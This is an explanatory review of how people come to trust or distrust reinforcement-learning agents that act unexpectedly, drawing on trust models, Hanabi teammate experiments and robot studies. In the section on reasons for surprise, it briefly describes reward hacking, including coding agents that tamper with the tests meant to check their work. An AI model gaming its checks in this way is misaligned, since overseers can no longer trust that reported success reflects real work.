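# Human trust in AI when reinforcement learning produces unexpected behaviour

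## Trust, surprise and why trained agents surprise people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. Designers reward a system for its results without specifying the steps, and the system often finds steps its users would not have chosen. For example, a heating controller trained to keep a house comfortable at the lowest cost might switch on the heat pump at three on a winter morning. This does the job well, because electricity is cheapest then and the walls hold the warmth until breakfast. But an owner who doesn't know about the night tariff may think the controller is faulty and go back to setting the heating by hand.

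In this episode, the action was unexpected, it was a good one, and the loss of trust that followed was undeserved. These three facts are separate, though easy to confuse. An action can be bad and entirely expected, and people sometimes keep trusting a system that has done nothing to earn it.

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines well before RL agents reached the public, mostly with autopilots, process controllers and alarms. Their cases include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

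### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, includes both cases. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", a definition many later studies have adopted. An agent can be a machine or another human being acting on the person's behalf. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the owner could work out exactly what the controller will do, or had nothing at stake, certainty and control would take the place of trust, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021).

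Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour, such as leaving the controller switched on, handing a task to a robot or accepting a program's advice. Intention and behaviour also depend on factors other than trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. Self-confidence matters too. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

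Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, leads people to misuse it, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads people to leave a useful system idle. Because capability varies with the situation, Lee and See add that trust should also be specific, changing with the functions and moments in which the system is strong or weak. The heating controller may be excellent on ordinary nights and useless in a week when a window is broken, so an owner with one fixed opinion of it will be wrong part of the time.

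Appropriate reliance is the behavioural version of this standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its user accepts all 100 answers, the user gets 90 right, which may be better than working alone, but has shown no judgement and has over-relied ten times. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured this ability objectively, and only 22 of the 729 search results met their criteria.

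Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Users of a trained agent usually know a lot about its performance but little about its process. Lee and See note that trust with only one basis can be volatile, so there is some reason to expect users to react sharply when the agent suddenly does something odd.

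### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) prints a typical questionnaire, with twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and most of the others express confidence, for example that it is dependable. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on current AI applications and drew up a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when the experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Some researchers ask about related attitudes separately. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña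 and colleagues gave card players different statements for trusting an agent, finding it reliable and understanding its intentions. Separate questions are useful when an agent behaves surprisingly, because a person may find it baffling and still think it reliable.

Questionnaires have known weaknesses. A rating at the end of a session misses how trust shifts during the interaction. Kohn and colleagues also complain that newcomers to the field tend to write their own questions without validating them.

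Researchers can instead observe how much work people delegate, how often they follow advice, how closely they monitor the system and how soon they take back control. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, tried this with an RL agent that was still learning. The only participant, a member of the study team, stood in a virtual landscape and had to leave a warm spot before each gust of cold wind. The agent learned to predict the gusts and made a hand-held controller vibrate in warning. The participant nearly always waited for the vibration with one version of the agent, but was much more likely to leave before it with another version that took longer to become useful. With a single participant, the study mainly demonstrates a method, and Brenneis and colleagues did not think the timings were enough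 to establish how he was using the signal.

That difficulty is general, because people can decide to rely on a system whether or not they trust it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives this as a reason for adding bodily measures such as brain responses. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) excludes the rate at which programmers accept AI-written code, reasoning that acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and their reported trust differed substantially from their behaviour. A finding about trust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers measured attitudes or behaviour.

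### How reinforcement learning works

In RL, the state is the situation the agent is in. For the heating controller, this is the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the price of electricity. The actions are the things the agent can do, which in this case are heating and waiting. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose to represent what they want. The controller's designers might subtract the cost of the electricity and a further penalty for every cold hour while people are up. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a table for a small problem, but in modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters.

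Programmers can also write a policy by hand, as a list of rules based on human knowledge of the task. Siu and colleagues contrast these rule-based agents with learning-based ones, which adjust their parameters through experience and don't require human expertise. A programmer can usually give the reason for a hand-written rule, but a learned policy has no author who can explain it.

To choose well, the agent must look past the next reward. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards:

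Q(state, action) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Invented figures can illustrate this for a controller deciding at three in the morning whether to heat the house. Heating now carries a penalty of 1, and the house is then warm at seven with no further penalty. Waiting carries no penalty now, but at seven the controller must buy electricity at the day price while the family dresses in the cold, for a combined penalty of 5. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value of heating is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and the Q-value of waiting is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so heating is much the better choice.

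The agent does not start with these numbers. It begins with arbitrary estimates, say zero for everything, tries actions, and corrects each estimate a little in the light of what follows:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × value of the next state − old estimate)

At first waiting has the higher estimated value, because heating carries an immediate penalty of 1. Suppose that after some unpleasant mornings the controller has learned that an unheated house at seven is worth −5. With a step size of 0.1, the next night of waiting moves the estimate for waiting from 0 to −0.45, a second night moves it to about −0.86 and a third to about −1.22. This is below −1, the value of heating, so the policy changes. Training leaves only a pair of numbers, without an explanation that mentions tariffs or walls.

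Developers train chatbots on the same principle, after first training a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The state is the conversation so far, and the actions are the pieces of text the network adds. In one method, people say which of two answers they prefer, developers train a second network to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers don't need human judges when a program can check the answer, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. In both cases the reward depends on the finished answer, and developers don't need to specify how to reach it.

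### Four reasons for the surprises

Some trained agents surprise people because they use a private code. Designers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself. In a cooperative game, two copies can settle on an arbitrary signal, such as a hint about red cards that means "play your oldest card". The score rewards any such signal that both copies follow, whether or not a stranger could guess it. Siu and colleagues collected published results for Hanabi, a card game in which partners exchange restricted hints about cards they cannot see in their own hands. One agent averaged 22.7 points out of 25 with its own copy and 1.0 with partners it had not met in training. Another agent's average fell from 24.0 to 3.0. Test conditions varied between the studies, but hardly enough to explain gaps of that size. Researchers have since designed training methods,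 such as Other-Play, to discourage these codes.

The heat pump at three in the morning is a different case, because the agent is making a trade-off over a longer period than the user has in view. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, as Brenneis and colleagues set it for their wind-predicting agents, a reward a hundred steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight. A person watching one step sees a drawback and no benefit. The benefit may arrive much later or be a problem that never occurs, which leaves the user with nothing to connect with the odd action.

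Sometimes, though, the agent's odd behaviour helps nobody, because the reward doesn't reflect what its designers intended. If the controller's only thermometer hangs in the hall, a policy that heats the hall and leaves the bedrooms cold can earn a perfect score, because bedroom temperatures don't affect the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Coding agents that tamper with the tests meant to check their work are a current example. Designers see such behaviour as the result of a mistake in the specification, but users, who have never seen the specification, find it inexplicable in a machine that had seemed to understand the job.

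Finally, an agent may face a situation that its training did not cover. A neural network returns an action for every input, and the action may look just as decisive when the input is unlike anything the network has seen before. For example, the past performance of a controller trained on mild winters gives little indication of what it will do at −25 °C. The user's knowledge of context can help here. Lee and See cite work on air traffic control decision aids in which training people on the situations that affected an aid's reliability made their trust more appropriate.

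An onlooker cannot easily tell a sound long-term choice from the effect of a defective reward, because both may look like heating at the wrong time. Only the defective reward justifies trusting the controller less.

### Measuring surprise

People predict what a system will do from a mental model, their own picture of how it works. Surprise is the degree to which an action departs from that prediction. Information theory supplies a way to put a number on it:

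surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the user gave the action before seeing it, and the unit is the bit. An action the user thought as likely as not carries 1 bit. A 1-in-20 action carries 4.3 bits and a 1-in-1,000 action about 10. The logarithm makes independent surprises add up, so that two separate 1-in-20 actions carry 8.6 bits between them.

The formula uses the user's probability for the action, which may be unrelated to the agent's own. A fully trained controller may always heat at three. An owner who gave this a 1 in 20 chance has a surprise of 4.3 bits, while a neighbour who has read the tariff and gave it an even chance has a surprise of 1 bit. The formula also does not measure whether the action was good, which helps anyone who wants to study surprise and quality separately.

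Low probability does not capture everything people mean by surprise. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits of surprisal, but people would be far more surprised by twenty heads in a row than by an ordinary mix of heads and tails. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane divide psychological theories of surprise into those based on probability or failed expectation and those based on making sense of what has happened. They favour the second group, and argue that the feeling of surprise is a person's estimate of the mental work needed to explain an event. Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because she was old and in declining health, which made her death easier to explain. Across eight experiments, they found that difficulty of explanation predicted people's ratings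 of surprise best. Partial explanations lowered the ratings, and asking people for several explanations instead of one raised them.

An explanation can make a trained agent's action feel less surprising without making the action any better, and a plausible false explanation might reduce surprise as much as a true one. Foster and Keane review evidence that people who have found a coherent explanation for a surprising outcome tend to think afterwards that the outcome was inevitable. A researcher who wants the probability in the formula should therefore ask people for it before the agent acts.

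Since surprise and quality vary independently, an agent's action can fall into any of four combinations, which the heating controller can illustrate.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected action** | The heating comes on at six as usual, and the house is warm at seven. | The controller overheats the study every afternoon, as the owner knows it will. |
| **Unexpected action** | The heating comes on at three, and the house is warm at seven for less money. | The heating shuts off during a hard frost, and the pipes freeze. |

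Failures harm trust less when people expect them. In studies of industrial control that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, because they can work around it. An unexpected failure gives users a reason to trust the system less and no chance to plan around the fault. An unexpected success gives them a reason to trust the system more, because the outcome was good, and a reason to trust it less, because they did not expect it. Lee and See report that a mismatch between an operator's expectations and a system's behaviour can undermine trust even when the system performs well.

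### A model of trust over time

Trust has a history, and a few researchers have tried to write that history as an equation. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat a person's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters fix its shape. Roughly speaking, α is the weight of good experience and β the weight of bad, each including whatever disposition the person brought along. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

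predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The two amounts, like the starting values, differ from person to person, and Guo and Yang estimate them from trust ratings.

Suppose α = 8 and β = 2, so trust is 0.80, and that a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 3 to β. One failure lowers trust to 8/13, or 0.62, whereas one success would have raised it only to 9/11, or 0.82. After the failure, the system needs 12 successes in a row to return to 0.80, which bring α to 20 against a β of 5. Trust falls more than it rises partly because failures carry more weight, and partly because high trust has more room to fall. Even if a failure added only 1, trust would drop to 0.73, and recovery would take four successes. Trust changes less after long experience. At α = 80 and β = 20, a failure with a weight of 3 lowers it only from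 0.80 to 0.78.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people, who each ran 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission and rated their trust after every trial. Each mission used four drones that detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability. Most failures moved trust more than successes did. When the model had data from ten training trials and a new rating every tenth trial after that, its predictions had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had average errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the drones' record, without the information about human behaviour that one of them would normally use. The model did not fit some people. Four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did, and some others' ratings rose and fell in ways the model could not predict.

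The order of outcomes also makes no difference in the equations, so ten successes followed by five failures give the same α and β as five failures followed by ten successes. However, Lee and See report evidence that when a system is unreliable at first, people trust it less later, even after it has improved. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, which is reasonable for a drone with a fixed detector but less so for an agent that keeps learning.

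With surprising agents, the greater difficulty is classifying an event as a success or a failure before trust can be calculated. In the drone experiment, a detection was either right or wrong, and Guo and Yang assume that the person learns which immediately. An unexpected but correct action is harder to classify. Trust rises from 0.80 to 0.82 if the owner considers the heating at three in the morning a success, but falls to 0.62 if the owner considers it a failure. The model has no term for surprise, and no rule for an event that a person first takes for a fault and recognises as a success only when the electricity bill arrives.

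## Hanabi: a learned teammate compared with a rule-based one

An odd action is easier to judge in a game that keeps score, because the score shows whether it did any harm. Researchers who study learned teammates have often used Hanabi, the card game in which players cannot see their own hands. Its rules also forbid conversation, so players must judge a partner mostly by the partner's moves.

The two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. To give a hint, the player picks a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card returns one token to the team. If a player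 plays a card that doesn't fit on any pile, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when the third is gone. Each card on the piles is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25.

### Why hints need interpreting

Tokens are scarce, and a single hint rarely identifies a card. Suppose you know from earlier hints that a card in your hand is red or blue and is not a 1. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so you could play a red 2 or a blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the description, and only three of them are playable. Going only by the literal content of the hints, you have a 37.5 per cent chance of playing the card successfully. But your partner can see the card and has just used a token to hint at it. If your partner tends to hint at playable cards, the odds are much better.

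The example comes from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), which calculated this literal probability for 9,017 plays by people on a public Hanabi website. Of these plays, 5.3 per cent failed, which was 26.2 percentage points lower than the hints alone predicted. If the players had always chosen the card that was safest on a literal reading, 15.6 per cent would have failed. The website's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap between predicted and actual failures. The gap was close to zero in simulated games between rule-based programs.

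People also read purposes into hints from machines. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two chose their hints by predicting what the person would do next, and the third, called Outer, did not. With all three, people played cards that looked about equally risky if the hints were taken literally, but 14.4 per cent of the plays failed with the most successful partner and 34.4 per cent failed with Outer. People seem to have kept taking the same risks with Outer even though its hints did not justify them.

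### Private conventions and Other-Play

The private codes that agents develop in self-play can mislead a human partner. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. Suppose a person receives this hint while holding one blue card, in fourth place. The person assumes the hint is about the blue card and plays it. If the card doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and the person concludes that the agent gives bad hints. A copy of the agent would have played the leftmost card and scored a point.

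Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simpler game to explain how these codes arise. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without consulting each other, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, two copies of an agent settle on one of the 1-point levers, say the third, and score the full point every time. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on the seventh. An agent from the first pair then scores nothing with an agent from the second, although each had a perfect record in training.

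Self-play searches for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the expected score when both players follow π. Other-Play changes the partner:

maximise the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

A relabelling changes the names of things in the game without affecting the score. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so a partner who has learned to pull the third may pull any of them once the labels change. The expected reward for pulling a 1-point lever is therefore 1/9, or 0.11. Only one lever is worth 0.9, so a partner can still identify it after relabelling, and pulling it earns 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way. The agent gives up 0.1 points to make a choice that a stranger could also reach independently.

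The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play training can shuffle them separately for each player at the start of every game. One copy's blue may then be the other's green. The "blue" code would fail in four games out of five, so the agent has no reason to learn it. The numbers cannot be shuffled this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to adopt a convention in which hinting a card's number means that it is playable. The partner will often play the card without knowing its colour.

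Early evidence suggests that Other-Play helps with human partners. Siu and colleagues list a self-play agent that averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 24.1 and 15.8. However, the human trials had few participants, each person played one game with each agent, and the games used only two deck orderings.

### The 2021 experiment

Other-Play was trained to play with unfamiliar AI partners and had the best record of any Hanabi agent at doing so. Siu and colleagues therefore expected people to score higher with it than with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based program, and to like it more. SmartBot averaged 23.0 points when paired with a copy of itself, but nobody had tested it with people.

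Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other. The order of the two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play, was counterbalanced, and nobody told the participants which was which. They rated twelve statements after each game and finally compared the two agents directly on eight questions. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received an extra $50.

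The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good partners, about 71 per cent of such experiments would still show a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 29 people and unmatched decks, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The order of play had a clearer effect, with people scoring higher in their second set of games than in their first.

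In the final comparison, participants preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also judged it more reliable, better at playing and better at understanding the game. All seven differences were statistically significant. Participants were divided only on mental workload, partly because some who found Other-Play undemanding had stopped trying to work with it. After several of his hints had no effect, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

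After each game, participants rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and neither the agent nor the player's experience had a significant effect on these ratings. A difference in trust appeared only when participants had played with both agents and had to choose between them. Ratings of comfort and teamwork already differed after individual games.

Much of the hostility to Other-Play came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 on a 7-point scale rated SmartBot about the same as the 10 less experienced players did, but they rated Other-Play far lower on teamwork, comfort and how well player and agent understood each other. These gaps were more than one standard deviation, which is large for a psychological experiment.

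Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games with each agent, out of a maximum of 75, were 70 with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot for the first participant, 57 and 28 for the second, and 68 and 48 for the third. The participant with the highest total over all six games, who scored 68 with Other-Play and 54 with SmartBot, also preferred SmartBot.

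These four people scored better with Other-Play, the agent they disliked, so the scores gave them little reason to prefer SmartBot. Luck with the deck may explain some of their scores, and they may have felt that they earned the points in spite of their partner. For the group as a whole, the scores did not justify the lower trust in Other-Play, although it may have been a fair response to the effort of playing with a partner they could not follow.

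Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who were also trained to play with strangers, whereas people learn Hanabi by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing it afterwards. The second is that some Other-Play agents use private codes, such as a colour hint that means the partner should discard the fifth card. This code works the same way for all five colours, so shuffling them would not expose it. A person who receives the hint will look at the cards it identifies and has no reason to discard the fifth.

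The other explanation is that a partner with unfamiliar habits makes expertise much less useful. Psychologists who study decisions under uncertainty have found that experts often act by recognising a familiar type of situation instead of reasoning everything out. As support, Siu and colleagues note that more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, whereas the link between experience and score was not significant with Other-Play. However, the correlations were 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, and such a small difference is weak evidence.

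They describe what people missed in Other-Play with two terms from robotics. A legible partner's actions reveal its intentions, and a predictable partner acts as you expect once you know its intentions. The two can conflict. A robot arm that swings wide to show which of two cups it is reaching for is legible, but someone who already knew the goal would expect it to take a direct path. Legibility matters a great deal in Hanabi because a misread move may waste a token or a life.

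The experiment had few participants, all unusually skilled, and compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent. Hanabi is also an extreme case, because the players' decisions depend heavily on one another and they cannot ask each other what they meant. Siu and colleagues warn against assuming that other kinds of teamwork would produce the same reactions.

### Which habits people dislike

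*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with more agents, designed to identify the behaviour that puts people off. The researchers first had a collection of Hanabi agents play one another, 125 games for each pairing, and measured how they behaved. They then chose eight agents for 241 people to play with. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game of each set did not count. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set they answered questions about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating.

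The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with that rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The second column leaves out RandomBot, a program that picks legal moves at random and plays so badly that it distorts the comparison. Every measure except the score with people comes from games between AI agents.

| Measure of the agent | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
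|---|---|---|
| Score with human partners | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same type (learned agents only) | – | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other types | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of action-and-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| How closely each action is linked to the teammate's previous one (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
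| How far each action keeps one meaning in all situations | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. With RandomBot excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. An agent's success with other types of AI, which was the reason for choosing Other-Play, did not predict the ratings at all. The best predictor was how strongly one player's action was linked to the other's next action. Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to this measure because they expected people to like a responsive partner, but not one that reacts only to the last move and never plans ahead.

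People also tended to prefer agents with more varied actions. This is consistent with the complaint about unpredictability, because a partner who plays, hints and discards as the situation requires can still be easy to follow. Predictability alone doesn't make a good partner, since one who discards on every turn is predictable but useless.

None of the correlations is strong, and the differences between them should be interpreted with caution. Each measure taken from games between AI agents has only one value per agent, so even with hundreds of ratings, the analysis compares only seven or eight agents. Many of the measures are also correlated with each other. The unexpected positive correlation for playing unplayable cards is due to RandomBot, which loses so quickly that it seldom has the chance to play a card already known to be unplayable.

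The evidence about irrational-looking moves is more direct. Siu and colleagues gave participants a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" and let them decide what that meant. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had known that the card would not fit. In 13 per cent of those that followed a discard, the agent had known that the card was playable. Each of these mistakes made up about 1 per cent of moves or less in games between the AI agents, excluding RandomBot, so people evidently notice them.

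Game theorists call a move like this dominated, because another available move is better whatever the partner does. Siu and colleagues estimate that when an agent discards playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating is 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. That figure should not be taken too literally, since only RandomBot made this mistake in more than half a per cent of its moves. Still, they think such moves help explain the poor ratings of Other-Play and a similar agent called Any-Play, both of which relatively often played cards they knew would not fit.

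The follow-up also changes what the 2021 experiment suggested about learned agents in general. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a form of RL that builds up conventions in stages. A first-level agent learns to treat its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, so it looks for no hidden meanings in them and takes hints literally. A second-level agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a first-level agent, and so on. Any convention that develops therefore has a literal starting point that a person might be able to reconstruct. People apparently objected to Other-Play's particular habits rather than to RL itself, since they liked another kind of RL agent more than agents with hand-written rules.

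SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues consider this largely consistent with the earlier work, but it is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021. One possible reason is that few people in the larger study played with both agents and could compare them. Another is that less practised players would be expected to rate the two similarly, as the novices had before.

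A third group, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), found a much wider gap between learned and rule-based partners in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, a study meant mainly to test two new questionnaires. The 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play and two with an RL agent. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.1 for the human partners, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the RL agent. The students' opinion of their own contribution to the team hardly changed from one partner to the next.

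This RL agent had learned the game with only the rule-based agent as a partner, and agents trained with a single partner typically make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. The students may have been right to rate it lower. The questionnaires also measured cooperation and the sense of being a team, which are related to trust but distinct from it. Attig and colleagues show that a badly prepared RL agent is an unpopular partner, but we cannot tell from their comparison whether the students rated it lower because it behaved strangely or because it played badly.

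### Predictability apart from performance

Testing whether predictability itself affects trust requires agents that perform equally well and differ only in the pattern of their errors. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, built such agents for a video game in which players shoot down missiles before they hit a city. The agents were simple programs that did not use reinforcement learning. An agent aimed the gun, and the player fired it and could take over the aiming at any time. Two of the agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles when they played alone, and two hit about 30 per cent. In each pair, one agent always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right, while the other missed in random directions.

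Thirty people played with all four agents and rated their trust in each from 1 to 11. Predictability made a difference only among the better agents, where the predictable one averaged 7.82 and the unpredictable one 6.28. The two worse agents averaged 2.16 and 2.17.

People also relied more on the predictable agent in the better pair. They took over the aiming for about 5 seconds of a 90-second round, compared with nearly 11 seconds with the unpredictable agent. They also defended the city better, destroying 82 per cent of the missiles instead of 72. Daronnat and colleagues had matched the agents' performance in simulations without a human player, but the two no longer performed equally once people played with them. Players could work around a constant error, as industrial operators do, but not a random one.

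The predictable agent was a better partner for people, so the extra trust in it was at least partly deserved. However, the players may have been responding to their better results, which makes the experiment an imperfect test of predictability alone. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, opinions differed even though the scores were level. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent's record when playing alone or with copies of itself is the wrong standard for deciding how much a person should trust it. McKee, Bai and Fiske similarly argue in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* that evaluating cooperative RL agents mainly on task performance can hide differences in trust and preference.

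### Would more human-like training help?

If unfamiliar habits are the problem, training agents on human play might help. Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026), in *Human or Agent*, tested how such training affects trust in two experiments, one online with the video game Seaquest and one with a physical robot doing a wire-loop task. They trained some RL agents with demonstrations from people of varying skill and others without human data. In the online experiment, participants trusted the agents trained on expert data significantly more than the other agents. With the robot, data from an experienced person raised trust only under some training conditions.

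Expert demonstrations can make an agent more skilful as well as more human-like, so the higher trust might be a response to better play. However, Bliek and colleagues also report a result that skill does not explain as easily. Participants who watched videos of human beginners also tended to trust them despite their weaker performance, although the differences were not always statistically significant. Bliek and colleagues conclude that trust depends partly on how human the behaviour looks. If so, human-like training has a drawback as well as benefits, because a familiar style could earn an agent more trust than its ability justifies.

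The most relevant Hanabi agents have not had a comparable test. Siu and colleagues mention piKL3, which uses human games to keep a learning agent close to human play and had some of the best reported results with human partners. They could not include it in their experiment because its developers had not released it, citing difficulties with the human data they had bought. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced a standard benchmark for this kind of work, partly because earlier human datasets and the agents built to imitate people were not public.

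Records of human games are also incomplete. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on them probably do not learn what happens when a partner loses trust mid-game and starts to play differently. Some situations that a human and a machine could get into together may hardly ever arise in games between competent people. People also play in different styles. Regular players on a website with published conventions read more into a hint than a beginner would, and an agent trained on their games might baffle the beginner.

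Making an agent understandable to strangers can lower its score. In the lever game, such an agent gets 0.9 points instead of 1. Some Hanabi agents have shown a similar loss, but others have not. In the 2025 tests, first-level Off-Belief agents, which interpret hints literally, averaged 21.3 points when playing with copies of themselves. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.2, slightly more than Other-Play's 23.9, and the Off-Belief agents were still among the best liked. Fukushima and colleagues found that the higher-level agents also inferred more from a hint than its literal content, much as human pairs do. The loss seems to come from using no conventions at all, and agents can recover it by using conventions built up from literal play.

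*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) states that most training methods developed since Other-Play still work by suppressing arbitrary conventions, and proposes that agents coordinate through shared attention to something in the game. Siu and colleagues recommend adding people's likely reactions to the reward, so that an agent earns points for the team's score and loses some for moves that a person would consider irrational. Penalizing real mistakes, such as discarding a card known to be playable, should do no harm. But people can look only a few moves ahead, so the penalty would also discourage moves that look foolish to them but help later, as AlphaGo's move 37 did in Go. Siu and colleagues suggest that designers could instead keep such moves and explain them to people beforehand.

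## A robot that leaves the agreed route

The Hanabi agents differed in skill as well as style, so it is hard to tell how much people disliked them for being surprising. Experiments with robots can separate the effect of surprise from that of skill. Researchers teach people a plan, have the robot depart from it, and vary what the robot says about the change and how the mission ends.

Experimenters scripted the surprises in these studies, and in one they steered the robot from the next room. None of the robots had learned its behaviour by RL. People's first reactions probably carry over to trained agents, because someone who sees a robot turn the wrong way cannot tell whether a script or a neural network chose the turn. It is less certain that explanations would work as well. An experimenter who scripts a turn also invents the reason for it and can state it clearly in one sentence. A learned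 policy has no ready-made explanation, and explanations computed from an agent's own values may be incomplete or hard to follow. Each participant also saw only one or two surprises, so the studies cannot show how people adapt to an agent that surprises them regularly.

### A change of search path

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a robot in an urban search-and-rescue scenario. The robot first followed its planned search path and later left it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search. The one after the deviation came in four versions, which differed in how the robot explained itself.

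People trusted the robot less after it left the agreed route. They also rated it lower on three qualities that psychologists use to describe a trustworthy partner: ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (acting in the other person's interest) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). These correspond roughly to the performance, purpose and process that Lee and See distinguish for machines. Viewers also held the robot more responsible for events than before, and the human less. The explanations that best limited the fall in trust justified the change by citing what the robot had detected in its surroundings.

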